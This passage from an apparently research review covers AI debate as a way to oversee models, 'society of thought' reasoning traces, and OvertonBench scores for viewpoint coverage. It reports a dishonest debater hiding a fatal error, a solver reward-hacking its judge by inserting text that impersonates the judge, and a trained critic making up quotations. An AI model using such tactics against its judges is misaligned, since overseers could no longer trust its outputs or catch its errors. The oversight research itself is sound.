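| 76–100 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 91 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. Alice couldn't have avoided losing by putting the extra prime elsewhere, because her counts have to add up and Bob would have followed the error there. The judge checked six sums and one number. For a range of a billion, the judge would check about 30 sums and still only one number.

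### What the complexity theorem proves

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one model offers evidence *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?" These questions make up the class NP. If a second model can reply with *y*, the judge can settle harder questions, of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts for every *y*?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

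If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses theoretically how many bits of the transcript a judge has to inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgements.

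The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge never gets the final small step wrong. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy for debates between real models before human judges.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who saw the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The debaters also couldn't falsify a pixel, whereas in most real arguments people can misstate the evidence.

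### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later test with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false. To win, Bob has to identify the range that contains the factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that Bob has unlimited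 computing power.

One solution, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of the brevity that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed Bob's task. He no longer has to find the false claim. He gives probabilities for Alice's claims, and she has to show where his probabilities are wrong:

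1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
3. Alice picks one claim to examine further and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size, and loses if she was wrong.

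In the 600-digit example, Bob can state that the number isn't prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that a claim is true, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She also forfeits the reward for agreeing with Bob's initial estimate, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

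Alice must also be able to win when she is honest, and Bob could try to stop her by assigning low probabilities to many true claims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The conclusion that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step makes the argument fail. If every available argument for a true answer is too unstable, the procedure rejects the answer.

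The guarantee may be hard to use in training. After *d* rounds of division, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and *d* is 5. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few claims at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

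In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, but the models did not learn it. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They couldn't test whether the design prevents obfuscation, because the models never played well enough to attempt obfuscation.

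### Do debates help judges?

Many experiments leave the debaters untrained and measure only whether the judge becomes more accurate. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers often make the consultant defend a wrong answer in half the cases.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a reading test in which the debaters had the passage and the judge did not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random, but such a consultant is easy to beat because it has to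 mislead the judge half the time. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer baseline, in which one model solved a problem and defended its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution, and was free to take either side. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The reported scores are the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones.

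| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and when the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs with no benefit, the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

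In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Human participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

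The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who dropped their first choice and guessed again would have gained almost nine points, about the same as the final gap between the two groups.

Discussion added little, as in the experiments on voting. When groups of people discussed the debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence gave 65.3%, the study's highest accuracy with human judges.

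The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 already knew most of the answers, so it was a poor test of whether debate helps a judge who can't settle the question alone. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A judge that stuck to the false belief may simply have been following its instructions.

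### Training by debate

The original proposal is about what models learn when they are rewarded for winning debates, which these experiments don't test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests it on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both a solver and a critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of judgements in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

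Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

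The critic's own texts were much less impressive. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned a reward. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution. The solver still did better with this critic than without one.

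It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a test that uses fewer resources than training and imitates it by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that win. On 28 coding, logic and proof questions, adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, however, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit. A solver may learn to exploit a fixed critic during long training, which is less likely to happen when solutions are selected from a limited set of samples.

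Besides better training, the safety argument in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires guarantees that models explore enough during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

### Judged debate and multi-perspective output

Judged debate and the role-prompting systems described earlier both produce text from opposing standpoints, but they differ in four ways.

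| | Judged debate | Multi-perspective output |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A model gains only if its opponent loses | Roles usually have no reward for winning |
| Who decides | A judge picks the winner | A synthesis step merges the texts, or the reader decides |
| Sides | Researchers often assign each model an answer, though the 2018 proposal lets models choose | Prompts assign standpoints, which may lead to any answer |
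| Right answer | The experiments presume that one exists | Several answers may be reasonable |

A model assigned a standpoint can reach different answers, as the nurse in Zohny's simulated ethics committee did when it voted for different rules on the two panels. A debater assigned an answer, however, has to defend it whatever the other side argues. Neither model holds the view it defends, unlike most participants in human deliberation.

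A good debate can also leave out relevant arguments. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, one model proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali, and the debate turns to whether a passport will arrive in time. Beaches and the weather may never come up, because each model pursues the single line of argument most likely to win. On the penicillin question, a debate between "tell the parents" and "don't tell them" would give neither model a reason to defend a third answer, which is to tell them only when they can use the information. If the models could choose their answers and expected the judge to favour honesty, both might argue for telling, and neither would argue for silence.

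Evidence that debate works is therefore weak evidence about answers that give several perspectives. Carro and colleagues could count a changed mind as an improvement because they knew which statement was true. If a debate about the penicillin error persuaded more people to tell the parents, nobody could count the change as an improvement on the same grounds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to check. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment does not settle this, and they expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from merely persuasive ones when no objective answer exists. Irving and colleagues also doubted that debate would move people away from mistaken moral views.

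Good coverage also does not show that a model can catch errors. An answer may present every reasonable view but support one of them with a false statistic, and the roles that wrote the other views had no incentive to look for the error.

Each method could still borrow from the other. A multi-perspective system, for example, could add a critic that checks only factual claims and must point to something the reader can verify. In Zohny's committee, such a critic could have quoted the written rule to the characters who misread the tie-break lottery. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one critique may be enough if the critic is better than the reader at spotting errors and the reader checks its objections.

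Judged debate could better accommodate agreement and questions without a single answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a model that successfully argues that nobody can settle the question. Under a similar rule, models debating the penicillin error might first narrow their dispute to whether families want to hear about near misses, which the judge could check in the surveys. If they still disagreed about whether sparing parents distress justifies silence, the debate could end by reporting that disagreement instead of a winner.

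## Perspectives inside a model's reasoning

Some reasoning traces read like a conversation even when the model had no role prompt and no other copy to argue with. Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more accurate partly because they simulate a "society of thought", an exchange between viewpoints. If so, a single trace may already provide some of what designers want from role prompts and multi-agent debate. A more ordinary explanation is that these models have learned to check their work, and that written-out checking happens to resemble a conversation.

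### Counting conversational behaviours

Kim and colleagues collected reasoning traces from six models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science, instruction following and deduction from stories. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B. Each pair shares a base model, but only DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were trained to reason at length. They prompted the other four models to write out their reasoning, so every model produced a trace.

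A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours:

- Question and answer: the trace poses a question and later answers it.
- Perspective shift: the trace moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the trace contains disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: the trace combines conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

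Reasoning models write much longer traces, so any behaviour is more likely to appear in them. Kim and colleagues therefore compared models on the same problems and adjusted for the logarithm of the word count. The table gives the adjusted difference in the share of traces that show each behaviour more than once.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 (percentage points) | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B (percentage points) |
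|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The difference of 1.2 points could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained 3.2 conflicts on average and DeepSeek-V3's contained 1.5, but this may be because DeepSeek-R1's traces were longer. This uncertainty weakens the case for the theory, because conflict is the behaviour that most resembles a debate.

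The judge also counted instances of 12 roles, such as asking for information, agreeing and showing tension, from psychologist Robert Bales's scheme for coding how people interact in small groups. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained 2.7 requests for information on average, while DeepSeek-V3's contained almost none.

Conversational behaviours were more common on harder problems. Traces averaged 6.9 perspective shifts on a set of graduate-level science questions and 1.5 on simple true-or-false logic problems. Both explanations predict this, since a hard problem gives a model more to discuss and more mistakes to correct.

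### Counting the voices

The judge then estimated how many perspectives each trace contained, answered a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one, and described its expertise. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4. The reasoning models' perspectives also varied more in expertise and in every personality trait except conscientiousness.

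To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speaker labels removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its estimates of the variation in speakers' expertise matched their biographies less closely (0.55), and Kim and colleagues had no comparable check for the personality scores.

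Every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often the judge finds several voices in one person's writing. A mathematician's rough notes, full of false starts and corrections, would be a better test.

The judge's instructions make such mistakes likely. They list "wait", "let me check" and a move from calculation to verification as possible signs of a new perspective, and the judge has to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. So if a model adds up some numbers and then checks the sum, the judge could count two perspectives.

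### Turning up a feature for surprise

Labels can show only that conversational text and accuracy occur together. To test whether one causes the other, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal state while it was reasoning.

At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the text so far. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers infer what it represents from the passages in which it is active. The experiment had four steps:

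1. The researchers took a dictionary of 32,768 features for the fifteenth layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.
2. For each feature, a model judge read about 50 passages in which it was active and decided which of them were conversational.
3. From the features that were active mainly in conversation and near the start of sentences, the researchers chose number 30939. It responds to words such as "Oh!", and a model summarised it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment".
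4. As the model wrote each fragment, the program replaced the activations *h* with *h* + *s* × *d*, where *d* is the feature's pattern and *s* is the strength of the change.

The model had to solve 1,024 arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. It solved 27.1% of the puzzles without the change, 54.8% at a strength of 10, and 23.8% at a strength of −10, which suppresses the feature. Strengths of 15 and −15 lowered accuracy, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

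Adding any pattern might have had some effect, so the researchers also tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 puzzles each. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. The surprise feature raised it by 27.7 points, so most of that gain must come from something more specific than a conversational style. Only the random conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences, which may explain part of the 4.2 points.

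In one published example of the surprise feature's effect, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the change, it wrote a short paragraph that used numbers it wasn't given, such as 2.5. With the change, it began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations and found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). This looks more like a switch to long trial and error than the appearance of a second viewpoint. The accuracy figures aren't adjusted for response length, so a useful control would make the unchanged model write equally long responses.

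It is also uncertain what the feature represents. Chen and Sojoudi (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active in reasoning traces. Across 22 set-ups, 45% to 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. The surprise feature may similarly respond to words like "Oh!" rather than to a change of viewpoint. If so, it would still have raised accuracy, but for a different reason.

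Kim and colleagues also report that the change activated more features related to personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length. But the descriptions of these features are unreliable. Feature 26139 appears in the list of personality features as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in the list of expertise features as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties", with identical activation figures. The second description is more plausible on arithmetic puzzles.

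### Rewarding accuracy, and starting from dialogue

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on the same kind of puzzle. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format, with none for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions followed by answers and conflicts both became more frequent. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely increased.

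The researchers then tested whether a model learns faster if it starts from dialogue. A larger model wrote two kinds of solution to the same 600 problems, one as a conversation between two to four characters and one in a single voice. All the solutions reached the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned small models on one kind or the other before applying reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after starting from dialogue (%) | Accuracy after starting from monologue (%) |
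|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

At step 40, a Qwen model with no fine-tuning had reached only about 6% accuracy, so most of the early advantage came from training on worked solutions of either kind. The two fine-tuned Qwen models ended with almost the same accuracy, but the gap between the Llama models remained.

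The dialogues and monologues in this comparison differed in content as well as format. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* treats the comparison as perhaps the strongest evidence in the study, on the grounds that only the format differed. In one published pair of solutions, the problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers from their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. In the dialogue, one character rules out the correct pair of factors, and another objects and corrects the mistake. The monologue goes straight to the answer. The dialogue therefore also teaches the model to catch an error. A fairer comparison would use monologues with the same errors and corrections.

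Fine-tuning models on dialogue about arithmetic puzzles also helped them learn to judge political claims, a set of 23,299 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Here Kim and colleagues compared them with models that had no fine-tuning, so the benefit may have come from practice with worked solutions and not from the dialogue. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim faster improvement only over base models, whereas their January abstract also mentioned the monologues.

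### Conversation or ordinary checking?

Kim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate that just over 20% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage passes through the conversational behaviours and Bales's roles that the judge labelled. To see which behaviours matter, one can multiply the number of extra instances of each behaviour in a reasoning model's trace by the change in accuracy associated with one instance.

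| Behaviour | Extra instances per trace | Accuracy change per instance (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles, mainly agreement | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| Question and answer | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Agreement makes the largest contribution, while shifts and conflicts go with slightly lower accuracy. These figures cannot establish a cause. In one chemistry trace, the judge counted "Yes, that makes sense" as agreement, but a model may write this because its reasoning has succeeded. A model that is failing at a problem may also change its approach more often.

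The labelled behaviours leave most of the advantage, about 25 points, unexplained. The supplement's text gives this remainder as 6 points, but only the 25.3 in its full table fits the claim that the behaviours account for just over 20% of the advantage.

Checking, backtracking and similar strategies account for almost none of the advantage by themselves, which seems to count against the ordinary explanation. However, the judge used a definition of checking from work on arithmetic puzzles, where checking means comparing a result with the target. The judge would probably miss many of the checks in a chemistry problem.

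The labels also overlap, and an analysis can't separate conversation from checking when the same sentences count as both. In one trace from the training experiment, the model tried four sums and noted each time that the result was not 14. For these attempts, the judge counted four questions with answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts and four checks. It then assigned the next sentence, "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem", to a second perspective.

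The steering experiment has the same problem. Steering the surprise feature increased all four conversational behaviours, but it also added an average of 5.8 checks per trace. In a second mediation analysis, about 22% of its effect on accuracy passed through checking and similar strategies, and the rest was unexplained.

In a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found little benefit from spontaneous changes of approach. They examined more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and counted a change only when the model abandoned one strategy for another. These changes occurred in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and were usually associated with lower accuracy.

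The study isn't a replication of the work on DeepSeek-R1, because it defines a shift much more strictly, uses far smaller models, and improved them only modestly through training. The main model went from 31% to 35% on mathematics, which left little improvement for shifts to explain. Still, the study is evidence that a "Wait" in a trace doesn't reliably mark an insight.

Prompting a model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the model a second time with the added sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy on mathematics rose by 8.4 points when the model was uncertain. The second run also gave the model another attempt, as self-revision does, so the gain doesn't depend on a second viewpoint.

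The evidence supports a narrower claim than the idea of a society of thought. Small models seem to benefit from text that contains questions, failed attempts and corrections. No experiment shows that they benefit further when these come from different viewpoints.

### What a trace reveals about the computation

A model's trace becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, so it can affect the answer without accurately describing the computation behind it. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared the trace with that computation. They defined eight roles based on the stages of human problem solving, such as planner, explorer and verifier. For each role, they prompted a model to act that way and then to avoid doing so, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the role's direction. They could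 then measure how strongly the activations pointed in each direction as the model reasoned.

A second model labelled each paragraph of the trace with one role. The match score is 1 if that role's direction ranked first in the activations, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. The baseline ranks the roles by how common their labels are, in the same order for every paragraph, without using the activations.

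| Model | Match score from activations | Match score from common labels | Accuracy before steering (%) | Accuracy after steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4 | 48.8 |

The activations beat the baseline in only two of the four models. Random directions predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as the role directions did. When the researchers strengthened or weakened particular roles in particular paragraphs, three models improved slightly and one became much worse (last two columns).

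The eight directions overlapped heavily, and the solver and verifier directions were among the most similar. Kim and colleagues' judge could count a move from solving to verifying as a change of perspective, but this result gives little reason to think that the model uses separate processes for the two.

The opposite mismatch occurred in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which wrote almost no paragraphs that explored alternatives even though its explorer direction remained active. Herrmann and colleagues could not tell whether the model was considering alternatives that it didn't write down or the direction represents something other than exploration.

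*A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* describes three internal processes that could produce the same conversational trace. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase help it reason, it may represent several distinct reasoners internally, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that merely looks like a conversation when written out. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the trace reflects a simulated group or a single mind simulating a discussion.

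Better results won't settle the question either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes continuing confusion about what reasoning models are doing, even though one from OpenAI solved a famous open math problem in a single attempt in May 2026.

### Questions of value

Kim and colleagues measured success by correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about questions that don't have one. Even in the political task, models only had to judge whether a statement was true, half true or false. Training that rewards correct answers also doesn't reward a model for preserving a reasonable view that it rejects, and reconciliation barely increased during this training.

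The perspectives the judge found were mostly roles in solving a problem. In the chemistry trace, they included a planner, a verifier and an expert who recalled similar reactions. One person with one set of values could play all of these roles. Differences in personality don't guarantee differences in values either, because an anxious character and a relaxed one may agree about what a hospital owes a child's parents.

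The closest example to a conflict of values comes from a task with no single correct answer, in which DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge identified seven perspectives, including one that proposed livelier wording and one that objected to adding "deep-seated" because it wasn't in the original. DeepSeek-R1 did weigh the competing aims of style and faithfulness in its trace, but this is only one sentence, and nobody tested whether the weighing improved it.

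In the penicillin case, a reasoning model might write, "Wait, has anyone confirmed that the child had no earlier dose?" The judge could count this useful check as a conflict of perspectives, even though it adds no view about whether the parents have a right to know. To test whether reasoning models consider more such views, researchers could give DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 the same contested questions and count the distinct value positions in their traces. They would also need to count the positions in the final answers, because a model may consider a view in its trace but leave it out of its answer.

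## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

To count the viewpoints in an answer, researchers need a reference set of viewpoints and a rule for deciding whether the answer represents each one. Existing measures differ in both, so the same model can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had the people who hold each view judge whether an answer represents it. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, scores a model's answer to a question in five steps:

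1. Each participant writes a short statement of their own view.
2. The participant reads the answer and rates how well it represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. The participant votes on at least ten statements by other people, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. An algorithm groups participants who voted alike. It picks the number of groups separately for each question, and each group stands for one viewpoint.
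5. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group's average rating is at least 4. The answer's coverage is the share of groups that it covers.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. In an invented example, participants read an answer about the penicillin error and fall into five groups.

| Group's view | Share of participants (%) | Average rating | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
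| Always tell the parents | 40 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Tell them if they can use the information | 20 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Tell them if they ask | 10 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Tell families only about errors that did harm | 25 | 3.6 | No |
| Leave it to the ward staff | 5 | 2.9 | No |

The answer covers three of five viewpoints, so it scores 0.6. Weighting each viewpoint by the size of the group that holds it raises the score to 0.7.

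With a threshold of 3.6, the unweighted score would be 0.8. An average can also hide how many people feel represented. If the fourth group had five members who gave ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, its average would be 3.6 and its view would count as missing, although three of the five felt fully represented. The paper's formal definition requires only that most holders of a view feel represented, so under that definition the view would count as covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0 and found that the same three models ranked highest each time, though the order of some lower-ranked models changed.

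The groups reflect real differences of opinion, but not always large ones. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

### Scores for eight models

The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States and tested eight models on 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and the other 45 concerned matters such as family, work and religion. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. The table gives the scores adjusted for question difficulty. Its last column gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of the human ratings.

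| Model | All 60 questions | 45 other questions | 15 political questions | Political questions, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.492 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.445 | 0.226 | 0.329 |
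| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.427 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.292 |

The abstract gives the range as 0.35 to 0.41. Across all 60 questions, only Gemma differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The ranking depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini was the most pluralistic model overall.

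On gun control, participants fell into six groups, and seven of the eight models covered none of them. The eighth, o4-mini, covered two: people who wanted stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage was therefore 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted by group size.

A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Of the real models, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. So the models' answers often fail to satisfy even the largest group, perhaps because people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

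Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the unweighted score to 0.69. This may overstate what the models can do together, because some groups will pass the threshold by luck when only the highest of eight ratings counts.

### Neutrality and willingness to argue

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, this could easily be due to chance. A real link is plausible, though, because a bland answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people believe, and an answer that presents a minority view may seem to favour it.

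Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) use the term "Overton window" differently in *POW*, to mean the range of political positions that a model will argue for when told to take an extreme role. They had 27 models write essays on 62 political propositions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's window covered 67.5% of the possible positions, but its essays leaned left and liberal when it had no assigned role. A model that can argue for many views on request may therefore still present only one in an ordinary answer.

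### Predicting the human ratings

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a person's written view and ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the person's rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the average of the person's other seven ratings.

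The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. This overstates the agreement, because most of each ranking matched by design. For each of the eight models in turn, the researchers replaced its human ratings with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. They then averaged the results. Ranking all eight models by the last two columns of the table gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking and first in the predicted one. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. Both figures cover only the political questions, because the researchers could not afford predictions for the rest.

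Three newer models, all from 2025, were scored on the political questions with the same method. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of any model tested. These scores are weak evidence on whether newer models cover more or fewer views, because the prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was off by 0.10, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1.

### Viewpoints from online discussions

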